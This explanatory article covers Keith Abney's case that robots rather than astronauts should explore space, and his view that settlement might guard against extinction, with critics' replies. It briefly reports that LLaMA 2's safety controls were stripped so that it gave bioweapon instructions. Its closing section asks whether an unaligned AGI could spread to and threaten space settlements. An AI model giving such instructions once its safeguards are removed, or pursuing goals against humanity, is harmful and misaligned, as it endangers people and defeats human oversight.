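# Keith Abney on Robots, Astronauts and Settling Space to Avoid Extinction

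## Who is Keith Abney, and what question did he raise about space?

Keith Abney is a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo who works on the ethics of robots, artificial intelligence, war and space travel. In a 2017 book chapter, "Robots and Space Ethics", he argued that robots rather than people should explore space. He allowed a possible exception for a permanent human settlement beyond Earth, because it might save humanity from extinction. His argument connects the policy dispute over whether to send astronauts or machines into space with the dispute in moral philosophy over how much people ought to give up to make extinction less likely.

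Abney studied philosophy at Emory University and theology at Fuller Theological Seminary. He then earned master's degrees in philosophy and in the history and philosophy of science at the University of Notre Dame, where he also completed all of a doctorate in philosophy except the dissertation. His page on Cal Poly's philosophy department site lists him as a lecturer, while Oxford University Press, which published the 2017 book, calls him a senior lecturer. He is also a senior fellow of the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, a think tank that began at Cal Poly in 2007 and studies the risks and ethics of new technologies.

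Much of his early work with the group concerned soldiers and weapons. In 2008 he wrote a report on autonomous military robots for the US Office of Naval Research with Patrick Lin, who directs the group, and the roboticist George Bekey. The three later edited *Robot Ethics* (2011), and Abney edited its successor, *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017), with Lin and Ryan Jenkins. The naval report is relevant to the space argument because it contains an early version of the account of risk that Abney still teaches.

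### The chapter's question

"Robots and Space Ethics" is the second-to-last chapter of *Robot Ethics 2.0*. Its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, begins by listing many space activities that raise ethical issues. Some concern safety, including defence against debris and asteroids, astronauts' health, and planetary protection, which means keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds and any alien ones off Earth. Others concern business and expansion, such as private companies, tourism, settlements, and terraforming, the remaking of a planet so that people can live on it. Abney then points out that discussions of all these activities tend to assume that human astronauts are needed.

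Dropping that presumption changes some of the issues much more than others. If no crew flies, nobody has to decide how much radiation a crew may accept. Asteroid defence remains just as urgent, though machines might do all of it. Human settlement is more difficult because people cannot delegate living somewhere to a robot, and Abney's exception applies here.

The philosopher John Danaher describes the chapter in detail in *Who Should Explore Space* (2019), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Danaher assumes for the sake of argument that there are good reasons to explore space, and asks whether they are reasons for *people* to go. He sorts them into the pursuit of knowledge, the hope of an open-ended and better future, and protection against threats to human survival. Sorting them is useful because wanting to learn about Mars doesn't by itself justify sending people there. On Danaher's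 reading, Abney thinks that robots serve most of these purposes so much better than people that we may be morally obliged to leave exploration to them, and that only the threat to survival might justify sending people.

Abney has returned to the subject several times since:

- **2017:** "Robots and Space Ethics", in *Robot Ethics 2.0*.
- **2019:** "Ethics of Colonization: Arguments from Existential Risk", an essay in the journal *Futures*.
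- **2019:** the special issue of *Futures* that contains this essay. Abney edited it with Kelly Smith, a philosopher and biologist at Clemson University. It opens with a joint piece by Smith, Abney and colleagues (2019), *The Great Colonization Debate*, in which all fifteen contributors argue with one another. The issue grew out of a 2018 meeting in Reno, Nevada.
- **2020:** "Space War and AI", on how the ethics of war must change for a new environment and for robotic fighters with superhuman abilities.
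- **2023:** a talk at Sonoma State University. The notice in Seawolf Living's *Forum in Law, Ethics and Society* promised a discussion of property in space, climate change and technologies with both civilian and military uses, all tied to existential risk from AI.
- **April 2025:** a lecture on AI and risk at Allan Hancock College in California.

### What makes a risk acceptable

The 2025 lecture is mostly about AI, but the argument about space relies on the same ideas. In his slides, *AI/Robots and Ethics*, Abney (2025) defines risk as the possibility that harm may occur, and warns that the word is ambiguous. Someone who calls a plan very risky may mean that harm is likely, or that the harm would be terrible. His example is an asteroid ten kilometres across hitting Earth, which would be very serious but is improbable, though not impossible, as the extinction of the dinosaurs shows.

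A simple rule for weighing a harm's probability against its severity would multiply them, so that people could tolerate a harm ten times as bad only at a tenth of the probability. Abney leaves open whether the function relating them should be linear or take some other shape, and whether it should be continuous at all. If it is continuous, extinction is a very large harm on the same scale as other harms, but if it jumps, the usual trade-offs may stop working for some harms. Abney later leans towards treating extinction as one of these.

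Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who bears it and whether they agreed to it, as well as on how probable and serious it is. Abney compares smoking with breathing other people's smoke. In *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), Lin, Bekey and Abney had already argued that the passive smoker has more to object to, even though the danger to him is smaller, because he never consented to it. Abney separates involuntary risk, where people know of the danger and refuse it, from non-voluntary risk, where they do not know of it and so cannot consent. He also asks whether consent counts for much without adequate knowledge, and he thinks it unrealistic to expect informed consent to AI from most of humanity, even if some indirect political consent were possible.

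Who is at risk also matters. Civilians in a war, for instance, do not normally have to face the risks that soldiers do. By these standards, a well-briefed astronaut who volunteers is a fairly easy case, at least if only the crew is in danger. An asteroid or a runaway AI threatens everybody, including people who have never heard of it.

### Asteroids and minefields

Abney also distinguishes risks by how they depend on time. A *state risk* comes from being in some condition, and the total risk grows the longer one stays in it. Death by asteroid is a state risk for anyone living on the Earth's surface. A *step risk* comes from a single transition and ends when the transition does. Crossing a minefield is usually a step risk, because the danger is the same whether the crossing takes one minute or ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already drawn this distinction, with the same two examples,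 in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The difference matters because a danger that is very unlikely in any one year becomes more likely than not if people stay exposed for long enough. Suppose the chance of a fatal impact in any one year is *p* and stays the same from year to year. The chance of at least one such impact in *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 1% over ten thousand years and about 63% over a million. A step risk doesn't depend on *n*, because the traveller faces the danger once, and waiting at the edge of the minefield doesn't change it.

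Some decisions trade one kind of risk for the other. Abney gives the example of slowing or stopping research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. He supposes a "fast takeoff", in which such a system moves quickly from human ability to far beyond it. Building it would then be a step risk. But if the step went well, the system could help reduce other dangers, including state risks that build up while humanity waits. Abney asks how anyone should decide in such a case but does not answer.

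Delay may be more useful than the minefield analogy suggests, though. Taking longer to cross a minefield is safer only if the extra time is spent using a mine detector, and a pause in AI research could likewise help if researchers used it to find out where the dangers lie. Founding a space settlement also looks like a step, away from the state risk of staying on one planet, but it would put the settlers in a new state with its own dangers, which would also grow with time.

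### Catastrophic and existential risk

Abney defines an existential risk, in words that come from Bostrom, as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A catastrophic risk, as he uses the term, may involve very great harm but leaves humanity able to recover. He classes climate change as catastrophic, since it may kill millions, but not as existential in the short or medium term. He also classes several harms from AI as catastrophic, including the use of AI tools in high-risk decisions about jobs, credit, health care, housing and policing.

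His most alarming example of a catastrophic risk comes from testimony to the US Congress in September 2023. A witness named Harris said that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Meta's language model LLaMA 2, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. SM2 Media's report on a lecture Abney gave under the same title quotes him as saying of such misuses that "none of them would make humans extinct".

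The line between catastrophic and existential risks is less clear than the examples suggest. An engineered disease could in principle be either, depending on how many people survived and what they could rebuild. Abney also asks which kind of risk cyberattacks on space systems are, and leaves the question open.

### The first-generation problem

Abney considers three standards for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Each person could decide individually, but people's attitudes to danger vary oddly, and one person's choice can endanger others who had no say. A community could rely on what a fair and informed member would believe. Or it could demand objective evidence or expert testimony that the danger is real. In 2008 Lin and colleagues thought that only the objective standard was plausible for military robots, but they saw a serious difficulty in it. They asked how anyone could prove that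 a risk is unacceptable unless a first generation had already suffered from it, and they called this the first-generation problem.

A switch that lets a human operator shut the robot down does not solve this, because the operator uses it only after something has gone wrong. Abney has also used the phrase more loosely, for a bad habit in public life. In a 2013 interview carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he complained that "we wait until something terrible has happened" and then draw up a poor plan in a hurry. Foresight can cure that habit, but the problem about evidence is harder, since even people with foresight may lack proof until the harm occurs.

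For military robots, the 2008 report proposed letting the first failures happen where they would hurt nobody. Engineers would test the machines at length in artificial environments without people, then put them through a series of harder and more realistic trials. The robots would encounter civilians only at the end. The authors conceded that no amount of testing could rule out horrible mistakes, so they would allow an army to deploy the robots once tests indicated that their mistakes were, on average, no worse than those of a typical human soldier.

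Abney extends this reasoning to AI in general. He argues that extensive, varied and realistic testing in virtual environments, before a system deals with actual people, could plausibly make many AI risks acceptable, including catastrophic ones. Testing would still miss some failures, but people could study them and change their policies. We could not learn from an existential failure "because we will not exist!" An existential risk may therefore remain unacceptable however rigorous the tests were.

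The two cases differ in what happens to the errors that testing misses, and here the argument seems right. Abney does not give a further reason that supports it. The 2008 solution relied on a comparison, since armies know roughly how often human soldiers make terrible mistakes and can hold a robot to the same rate. Nobody has a record of past human extinctions from which to work out a tolerable rate. However, the argument fits extinction better than the other half of the definition. If a disaster permanently curtailed humanity's potential without killing everyone, the survivors might understand perfectly well what had gone wrong but would be unable to repair it.

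Abney's optimism about catastrophic risks is easier to doubt. Earlier in the same lecture, he quotes a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said that the military tests its machines until they break but can't do this with deep learning software. If he is right, virtual trials may miss a lot. The first victims of a catastrophe also gain nothing from the lessons others learn from it. Humanity's ability to recover doesn't by itself make the risk acceptable to the people it would kill, so it still matters who is exposed and whether they consented.

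Abney then asks whether existential risks need a new ethical framework, and contrasts person-affecting with person-neutral ethics. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for a particular person, so the harm of extinction is the harm to the people alive when it happens. A person-neutral view also counts the loss of all the lives that would have followed, which makes extinction far worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone but leaves enough survivors to start again.

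## Why does Abney think robots should do the exploring?

Abney's case for robots begins with the human body, which needs a great deal of protection to survive in space. As Danaher reconstructs it on Philosophical Disquisitions, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Robots need no air, food or water, and they don't depend on the microbes that keep a human body healthy.
2. Robots avoid the bodily and psychological harms that astronauts suffer.
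3. People matter morally in a way that robots do not, so an accident is far worse with a crew aboard.
4. Where a robot can do the job, then, sending people is hard to justify and may be wrong.

The argument holds even though space is dangerous for robots too. Probes crash on landing, debris hits them, and they wear out. Danaher treats these losses as a warning, since each failed landing on Mars could have killed a crew. But the conclusion depends on robots being able to do the job, which leaves Abney room to make an exception for settlement.

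### What spaceflight does to people

Abney had already written about the dangers to astronauts in *Introduction to Astronaut Bioethics*, a 2014 Slate article with Lin. It describes a life of constant stress in a tiny community, without privacy or live conversation with anyone on Earth. An astronaut who became psychotic on the way to Mars could not get the treatment available at home. Lin and Abney also imagine a ship with a slow leak, five days from Mars. All four people aboard will suffocate unless one of them dies at once, and the captain must decide who, a choice that no robotic mission would require.

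Yet Lin and Abney add that they do not mean these problems as objections to exploring space. The 2017 argument is stronger because it compares sending a crew with sending a machine. A crew might reasonably accept a danger when nobody else can go, but accepting it is harder to defend when a machine could go instead.

Radiation is the hazard with the clearest numbers. An astronaut's total dose from spaceflight must stay below 600 millisieverts (mSv, a measure of radiation weighted by the harm it does to the body) over a career, according to NASA's *Radiation Protection Technical Brief* (2023). The limit is the same for all ages and sexes, and NASA bases it on the risk to 35-year-old women, the group thought most susceptible to cancer from radiation, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *New radiation limits for astronauts could make spaceflight fairer*. The Apollo moonwalkers received only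 a few dozen mSv. A Mars mission would give its crew around 1,000 mSv, two-thirds more than the career limit, unless NASA finds a way to reduce the dose.

Engineers are working on protecting astronauts from radiation. Tomaswick (2026) reports in *Glowing Salt Crystals Tracked Radiation Aboard Artemis I* that the uncrewed Artemis I flight around the Moon carried two mannequins fitted with hundreds of radiation sensors. ABC News' *Radiation vest tested on NASA moonshot can cut exposure in solar storms* (2026) reports that a protective vest tested on the same flight could sharply reduce the dose that lunar astronauts receive in severe solar storms. But on a long flight, the crew is also exposed to cosmic radiation from the wider galaxy.

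Other hazards don't yet have such firm numbers. People lose muscle and bone in orbit. On Mars they would live with fine dust, and scientists don't fully understand how it affects health. NASA's *Establishing Crew Exposure Limits of Martian Dust* (2026) addresses this problem. Lin and Abney also worry about gut bacteria, because nobody knows much about what long spaceflight does to these bacteria.

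The evidence for all this is thin. According to Danaher, Abney cautions that studies of astronauts' health are somewhat dubious because so few astronauts have flown. Researchers at Arizona State University call this the "small 'N' problem" in *Protecting Astronaut Health* (2025). They add that low Earth orbit, where nearly all astronauts have worked, is very different from deep space, and that astronauts must be followed for a long time to tell which changes in their bodies are reversible.

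With so little data, the harms could turn out smaller than Abney fears, but it is also harder to defend sending people on the ground that they volunteered. If consent requires adequate knowledge, as Abney's account of risk suggests, then a volunteer for Mars can consent only to taking an uncertain risk. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Ethics Principles* compares astronauts to people in early drug trials, who accept partly unknown risks for benefits that go mostly to others. The committee thought long missions would almost certainly break some of NASA's health standards. It held that a duty to avoid harm remains even when the people at risk have agreed, though it did not conclude that such missions must be wrong.

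Consent is therefore a serious but incomplete reply to Abney. People may take large risks for a good enough purpose, so the case for sending astronauts depends largely on what they can achieve that robots can't.

### Do astronauts do better science?

Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck College London, thinks astronauts get more exploring done than robots. Crawford (2012) compares the Apollo 17 astronauts, who covered 35.7 kilometres of the Moon in three days, with the Mars rover Opportunity, which took eight years to cover 34.4 kilometres. The Apollo crews brought home 382 kilograms of samples from more than 2,000 places, while three Soviet robotic missions returned 0.32 kilograms from three places.

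He also draws on experiments and expert opinion. At the Haughton crater in the Canadian Arctic, researchers compared a person in a spacesuit with a rover controlled from California. They concluded that people could be ten to a hundred times more productive per unit of time than robots controlled from Earth. Steve Squyres, who led the science team for Opportunity and its twin Spirit, wrote that a person could do in under a minute most of what his rovers did in a perfect Martian day. Crawford bases his higher estimate, a 1,500-fold advantage, on the almost 1,500 minutes in a Martian day.

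Crawford then counts scientific papers. The Apollo astronauts spent a total of 12.5 days on the Moon, and their missions produced over a thousand times as many papers per day of fieldwork as the two rovers. But counting papers per day favours the astronauts, because rovers can work on the surface for much longer than crews can. Much of the difference also comes from the samples the astronauts brought back. Crawford points out that the small Soviet sample missions came second in total papers, ahead of robotic missions that brought nothing back. So part of the advantage he credits to people may come from returning rocks to a laboratory, which robots can also do to some extent.

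Crawford puts Apollo's cost at about $175 billion in 2011 money, 70 times that of the mission that took the Curiosity rover to Mars. Because Apollo visited six sites and Curiosity one, the cost ratio per site is about 12. He argues that crewed missions are 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as robotic ones but only 10 to 100 times as expensive. He adds that governments mostly pay for astronauts for political and industrial reasons, and that science accounted for only about 1.2% of Apollo's budget. This is a good argument for a scientist hoping to add instruments to a mission that will fly anyway, but it doesn't help much with Abney's question of whether the crew should fly at all.

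The two sides also draw different conclusions from the repair of the Hubble Space Telescope. Crawford treats the five Shuttle missions that serviced it as the best demonstration of what astronauts can do for large instruments in space. In an excerpt in WIRED from their book *The End of Astronauts*, the astronomy writer Donald Goldsmith and the cosmologist Martin Rees agree that the repairs were astronauts' greatest achievement since Apollo. But each mission cost about a billion dollars, roughly the price of a new telescope, and by one estimate the five together cost as much as seven replacements.

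### Are the limits of robots temporary?

Abney does not answer Crawford directly, but Danaher finds two possible replies in the chapter. One is that robots already supply most of what we know about space, and nobody has shown why that should change. This is true, but it only partly answers Crawford, who compares robots and people in a place that both have reached. Only robots have gone beyond the Moon, so they have taught us more partly because people have been unable to go there.

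The better reply is that claims of human superiority usually depend on the current limits of robots. As machines improve, they should become able to do the investigations that now seem to need a person. Crawford expected this progress to be costly. In 2012 he noted that Mars missions were getting larger and more expensive because planetary surfaces are rough and the scientific questions were getting harder.

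Later missions partly support Abney. China's robotic Chang'e 5 and Chang'e 6 missions brought back about 3.7 kilograms of lunar material in 2020 and 2024, more than ten times the Soviet total but only about a hundredth of Apollo's. In December 2025 NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars, about 450 metres in all, along routes that a generative AI model had planned. Human planners normally do this work, and engineers still checked the commands before sending them. By comparison, the Apollo 17 crew drove an average of nearly 12 kilometres a day on the Moon.

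Driving is also only part of fieldwork. On that same Apollo mission, a geologist noticed strange orange soil, probably left by volcanic activity that nobody had suspected. Rees concedes in PoliticsHome's *The case for public funding of astronauts weakens as robots improve* that today's rovers may miss startling discoveries that no human geologist could overlook. He still thinks the case for crews weakens with each advance, because machine learning and sensors are improving quickly and crews still cost far more than robots. The evidence so far fits a prediction that robots will steadily improve, but it doesn't yet include one that can match a geologist in the field.

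Crewed flight has advanced as well. In 2026 the Artemis II astronauts flew around the Moon and returned safely, as Rocket Talk's *Robot as Astronaut* notes. They were the first people to travel beyond low Earth orbit since 1972. Because they did not land, their flight doesn't show whether astronauts would do better science than a modern rover.

Abney's argument also has a tension, because it depends on robots becoming more capable while their loss continues to matter less than a human death. If a machine with a geologist's judgement also had feelings or interests of its own, sending it to be destroyed might need justifying too. Such judgement wouldn't necessarily come with feelings or interests, and current rovers raise no such worry. But Abney's 2025 slides list "the AI itself" among those for whom a risk might or might not be acceptable.

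### Art, ethics and politics

Crawford also makes a cultural case for exploring space. In *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, Crawford (2015) starts from the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's fear that a peaceful, unified world would have nothing left to strive for. He argues that space exploration could keep such a world creative. Artists respond to what people perceive and feel, so new landscapes and experiences should lead to new art. He borrows the philosopher John Locke's idea that we can't imagine anything truly new and have to discover it.

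Philosophy would gain new problems, such as whether it would be wrong to confine several generations of people to a slow starship, and whether settlers may take over a planet that has its own life or might develop it later. Others are whether distant colonies could remain democracies and whether any government could unite them. Crawford returns to these gains in *Widening Perspectives* (2019), but also warns that some people could use what space exploration makes available destructively, so expansion would need suitable political institutions.

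Danaher finds no answer to this part of Crawford's case in Abney's chapter. He suggests on Abney's behalf that artists could learn from robotic missions, that the gains may be too vague to matter much, and that it seems odd to endanger people to give philosophers new dilemmas. In an earlier post, *The Intellectual Case for Manned Space Exploration* (2018), he also doubted how new the dilemmas would be, because philosophers often apply old concepts to new cases, and he thought there might be other frontiers, including virtual reality.

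Crawford's own paper suggests a further reply. He writes that the possibility of alien life will stimulate moral philosophy, whether or not anyone finds it. If so, philosophers can start before anyone sends a crew. One of his questions, about the rights and responsibilities of an intelligent space probe, even requires a robot. He also argues on scientific grounds for carrying sophisticated instruments to other stars, which robots could do.

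The political questions are different, since a colony's constitution is only a theoretical exercise until people live there. Art is the harder case for Abney. Photographs from a rover can inspire a painter, but they can't provide the experience of standing on Mars, which is what Crawford values. Abney could still argue that the experience isn't worth the danger, even though a robot can't provide it.

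### The appeal to the human spirit

Many people want humans to explore because they see exploring as part of a good human life, and because a future in space would be more open than one confined to Earth. According to Danaher, Abney almost concedes that this requires people to take part, but makes three points in response.

Abney's first reply is that space tourism could satisfy people's wish to go. Human spaceflight would then be a luxury that travellers pay for themselves, and public money for exploration would go to robots. A tourist's body is as vulnerable as an astronaut's, so the reply works only if private travellers may accept dangers that a government should not ask its employees to face. Rees and Goldsmith seem to think they may. The Space Shuttle crashed twice in 135 launches, a failure rate of about 1.5%, and in WIRED they predict that private adventurers would gladly accept such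 odds. They don't expect routine tourism for at least twenty years.

Abney also asks what else the money spent on astronauts could pay for. NASA has spent 60% more on human exploration than on robotic missions, Rees says in InsideHook's *What's Lost When Robots Replace Astronauts*, though only robots have reached the outer solar system. The International Space Station has cost about $150 billion. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) reports a remark by Adrian Hooke, a NASA engineer, that a fraction of the station's cost could put an orbiter around every planet. The objection is strong where one budget pays for both astronauts and robots. But if Crawford is right about why governments fund astronauts, cancelling a crewed programme might not release the money for robots, let alone for medicine or poverty relief. Anyone who compares space with those causes also has to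 ask whether the robots are worth their cost.

Finally, Abney proposes that people take part through virtual reality. A person on Earth would wear a headset, and perhaps gloves that convey touch, and explore through a robot's body. Danaher likes the idea but doubts it would work, because signals take time to travel.

The delay depends on the destination. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a user who moves the robot's hand must wait at least 2.6 seconds to see it move. That is awkward but perhaps tolerable for slow work. A signal to Mars takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. The wait is therefore 6 to 44 minutes, which is too long for anyone to steer a body. Crawford likewise says that remote control in general cannot work effectively on surfaces beyond the Moon.

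Software could hide some of the delay. The robot could scan a valley and send home a detailed model, which a user on Earth could walk through without lag. But she could not turn over a real rock and immediately see what lay beneath it. This is close to the "largely passive space simulator" that Danaher fears. Operators orbiting Mars could control a robot almost instantly, but they would first have to make the dangerous flight that virtual reality was supposed to make unnecessary.

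### Replacing people or assisting them

Rees and Goldsmith reach a conclusion close to Abney's with fewer moral commitments. They argue that robots explore better for less money and without risk to life. NASA listed twenty breakthroughs from the space station, and Rees and Goldsmith judged that robots could have done the work behind seventeen. The other three concerned muscle and bone loss, growing food and identifying microbes, which matter in space mainly because people are there. But they don't suggest a duty to keep people at home. They expect everyone to cheer the private pioneers, and Rees objects to making taxpayers fund them.

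The philosopher Maurizio Balistreri has reviewed the arguments for human and for fully automated missions without explicitly taking a side. Umbrello and Wood (2023) reject the choice between the two in their reply, *Humans versus Robots in Space Exploration and Colonization*. They argue that certain voyages should be human-centred, with people making the main decisions and robots assisting them. Crawford, though enthusiastic about astronauts, also thinks the most efficient exploration would combine humans and robots.

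Abney could accept much of this, since his argument applies job by job and people can direct robots without travelling with them. How much they can direct from Earth again depends on distance. Someone on Earth can respond to a surprise on the Moon within seconds. With Mars, a response can take most of an hour, so either a crew there or the robot itself has to make any urgent decision.

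## Does the risk of extinction, including from AI, create a duty to settle space?

The usual moral argument for settling space has two premises. Ian Stoner, in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species*, states it for Mars:

1. We should act so that the human species lasts as long as possible.
2. Colonising Mars is likely to achieve that.
3. So we should colonise Mars.

Stoner, a philosopher at Saint Paul College, notes that critics and supporters usually grant the first premise and argue about the second. He lists Abney's 2019 essay in *Futures* among the exceptions, which defend the first premise by arguing that rejecting it would be incoherent or misanthropic.

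Abney's case for robots reduces the need for settlement, because nobody has to move to Mars to escape a danger that a machine can remove. In 2022 NASA's uncrewed DART spacecraft successfully tested deflection on an asteroid about 160 metres across. On this reasoning, robots should first reduce the risks on Earth, and a settlement would be insurance in case they failed. That insurance could still be useful, since a ten-kilometre asteroid would be much harder to move and spacecraft can't stop a pandemic. But it works only if the settlers can live without supplies from Earth, because a base that needs spare parts at every launch window would fail soon after the shipments stopped.

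### How much is the future worth?

In his 2025 slides, Abney gives two arguments for the first premise. One is consequentialist, judging actions by their results. The expected utility of an action is the probability of a benefit times its size, minus the probability of a harm times its size. Abney reasons that extinction would destroy near-infinite value, so any chance of it outweighs any finite good. Standard consequentialists should therefore put existential risk ahead of hunger, poverty and cancer.

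That step doesn't work, because a near-infinite number is still finite. Suppose extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, and some project lowers the chance of extinction by 10^-20. The project then saves 10^16 × 10^-20 = 0.0001 lives in expectation, so saving one person from drowning does ten thousand times as much good.

If extinction were a truly infinite loss, the conclusion would follow again, but it would be useless. Seth Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, thinks there is some chance of an infinite future, since our descendants might be able to move to other universes. But then every project with any chance of preventing extinction has infinite expected value, and the rule gives no reason to prefer a good asteroid survey to a nearly hopeless one.

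The consequentialist can make the case with finite numbers, though. With 10^16 lives at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. But she does need some evidence that settlement would reduce the risk by that much.

She also needs to count people who don't yet exist. Joseph Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate of at least 10^15 future people, which assumes a 1% chance that civilisation outlasts the roughly one billion years that Earth stays habitable. If total well-being matters, it would be an enormous loss if these people never existed. Gottlieb thinks much the same follows if average well-being matters, provided lives keep improving, because so many future people would dominate the average. On a strict person-affecting view, however, nobody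 loses anything by never being born. People alive today would still have a strong reason to prevent a disaster next year, but much less reason to found a colony that could support itself only after their deaths.

A longer future is also not necessarily a better one. Gottlieb points out that someone who gives enough extra weight to suffering and expects settlement to increase it should oppose settlement, even if settling space makes extinction less likely.

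### The Extinction Principle

Abney also argues from duty. His Extinction Principle is that one must "never … allow the extinction of all creatures capable of moral obligation". He reasons that absolute duties need somebody who can obey them, so keeping such beings in existence is itself an absolute duty, and one that overrides any duty it conflicts with. If colonising other planets minimises existential risk, he concludes, it is our highest duty. He adds that virtue ethics, which is based on how a person of good character would act, may lead to a different conclusion.

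The first inference is doubtful. A duty can bind everyone who exists without requiring that someone always exist to be bound by it. For example, people must keep their promises, but they don't have to make new ones just so that there are always promises to keep. A defender could reply that moral agents, unlike unkept promises, are valuable in themselves. That is plausible, but people ordinarily weigh one value against others, and Abney wants a duty that always outweighs other values.

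He also shifts from a duty never to allow extinction to a duty to minimise its risk. No policy brings the risk to zero, and more spending could almost always lower it a little further. An absolute duty to minimise it would therefore leave no money for hospitals or schools, except where they helped the species survive.

In another way, the principle requires too little, because it doesn't mention human beings. Abney's slide refers first to "creatures" capable of obligation and then to "things" capable of obeying duties. If some AI systems could have obligations, their survival would satisfy the principle even if every human were dead, and even if the AI systems had killed them. The survival of intelligent aliens would satisfy it too. Abney's definition of existential risk has a similar gap, since it refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which might well include AI.

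Scholars disagree about whether a machine could qualify. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2020), edited by Yvonne Masakowski, William Casebeer argues that engineers can and should build an artificial conscience so that autonomous systems can reason about moral issues alongside soldiers. In another chapter, Pauline Shanks Kaurin and Casey Hart argue, in effect, that even the most sophisticated AI is an instrument of war, on a continuum with swords and chariots, and they doubt that this will change soon.

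If a machine with Casebeer's artificial conscience counted as a moral agent, the easiest way to obey the Extinction Principle might be to send a few such machines to Mars instead of people. This would fit Abney's preference for robots. Anyone who thinks sending machines is a poor substitute for human survival needs a principle about humans, or about whatever in human life the machines would lack.

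### Is it incoherent to accept extinction?

In the special issue of *Futures* that Abney co-edited in 2019, the ethicist Brian Patrick Green made an argument close to Abney's, writing of a "moral imperative" to expand beyond Earth quickly. *A Bright Future for Settler Colonialism?* summarises the reasoning behind this view as being that morality itself would die with humanity. Linda Billings, a consultant to NASA's astrobiology programme, took the opposite view in an essay titled "Colonizing other planets is a bad idea". She told Clemson University that once people land on Mars, they will contaminate it for further scientific exploration.

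Contamination is a real harm, but probably not a decisive reason against settlement if settlement would save humanity. Gottlieb, in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, imagines that our best hope of curing cancer lies inside a newly found pyramid, and that researchers can reach it only by destroying the pyramid. He thinks destroying it would be permissible even if the chance of getting the cure were only 30%, and that saving the species would justify more than curing cancer would. The comparison assumes that a colony has a reasonable chance of saving the species.

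Green goes further in a later textbook, which Stoner quotes. He accuses people who welcome extinction of contradicting themselves, because they offer "an ethical argument for removing ethics from the universe". Stoner answers with a story in which an explorer named Bea crashes on a distant planet and can never contact Earth again. Its inhabitants, the Rock Lobsters, are gentle and intelligent creatures who are kind to her but have no concept of obligation. Bea discovers that her brain waves are poisoning nearly all the life around her. If she lives, thousands of species, including the Rock Lobsters, will be extinct within ten years. She looks for a technical solution, finds none, and lets herself die.

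Bea is the only moral agent on the planet, so her choice removes ethics from it. But she doesn't contradict herself, just as a soldier doesn't when he falls on a grenade to save his friends. Green might object that other moral agents remain on Earth. Stoner replies that Bea doesn't know whether they do, and that her ignorance shouldn't change her decision.

The story answers the charge of incoherence and challenges the Extinction Principle. In another version Bea's own thoughts are harmless, but she has frozen embryos, and bringing a child to term would destroy the Rock Lobsters. Stoner thinks she must remain childless. Suppose she also knew that no other moral agents existed anywhere. The Extinction Principle would require her to have the child, if that could keep her species going, whatever happened to the planet. Readers who think she is still allowed to refuse don't believe the duty is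 absolute.

The ordinary reasons for wanting humanity to survive still hold, and Stoner says defenders of settlement should rely on those. He then argues that we are in Bea's position, because we keep destroying species we value, and that we should therefore prefer to die out sooner rather than later. This is harder to accept. To the objection that people could live less destructively, he replies that we would then have a duty either to change or to disappear. Humanity could meet that duty by changing. Also, the Rock Lobsters would be safe once Bea was gone, whereas elephants and whales would still face the next large asteroid, with nobody left to deflect it.

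### Why a second planet might help

The second premise depends on separating people so that one disaster can't reach them all. Gottlieb (2023), citing Abney's essay, divides humanity into "pockets". An event causes extinction only if it strikes every pocket. Settlement would make some pockets independent of others, so fewer events would strike them all.

How much a second planet reduces the risk of extinction depends on whether the dangers to the two planets are independent. Suppose each planet has a one-in-ten chance of losing its whole population over some long period. If the dangers are independent, the chance of losing both populations is one in a hundred. The chance remains one in ten if whatever destroys one population always destroys the other.

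Asteroids are close to the first case. War is somewhere between the two. In an earlier paper Stoner objected that we would carry war and environmental destruction with us to Mars. Gottlieb answers that a nuclear war could break out on Mars, but a war on Earth would not necessarily cause one there. He also thinks a distant colony would protect people against pandemics, something asteroid defences cannot do.

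AI is a harder case, and Abney mostly asks questions about it. He suggests regulation and audits for catastrophic AI risks before companies deploy their systems. Critics worry about "audit-washing", in which companies exploit loopholes to pass an audit without meaningful review. Abney then asks whether audits fail altogether for existential risk, because of the first-generation problem: no one would be left to learn from a mistake. He suggests that settling space may be the only solution, and that the burden of proof may fall on those who oppose exploring it.

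He then raises three doubts. Settlement might extend or worsen conflicts on Earth, it has opportunity costs, and AI or robots might do the job better. He doesn't resolve these doubts in the slides, but he ends with a plea to think carefully before the "next leap", so that settlers don't take our present problems and risks with them. Audits and a space backup could both fail, so the weakness of audits isn't evidence that a backup would work.

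### Could an AI reach the settlers?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks a backup settlement in space would not protect humanity from AI. He says in *The Precipice*, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Space settlement and the time of perils*, that the risks of disease, war and tyranny are somewhat correlated between planets. The risk from unaligned AGI, whose goals conflict with ours, is "almost completely correlated", so if it strikes one planet, it will probably strike them all. Gottlieb accepts AI as a plausible exception to his argument, but adds that settlement can still remove risks that are less closely correlated.

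The forum post disagrees with Ord about AI. A hostile system that travels as information needs someone to receive it, and some settlers might refuse to listen. People who left Earth for religious or moral reasons, or specifically to escape extinction, might cut off contact and enforce the ban. Some might use their own superintelligence to block hostile messages. With enough settlements, only a few would have to succeed in keeping the hostile system out.

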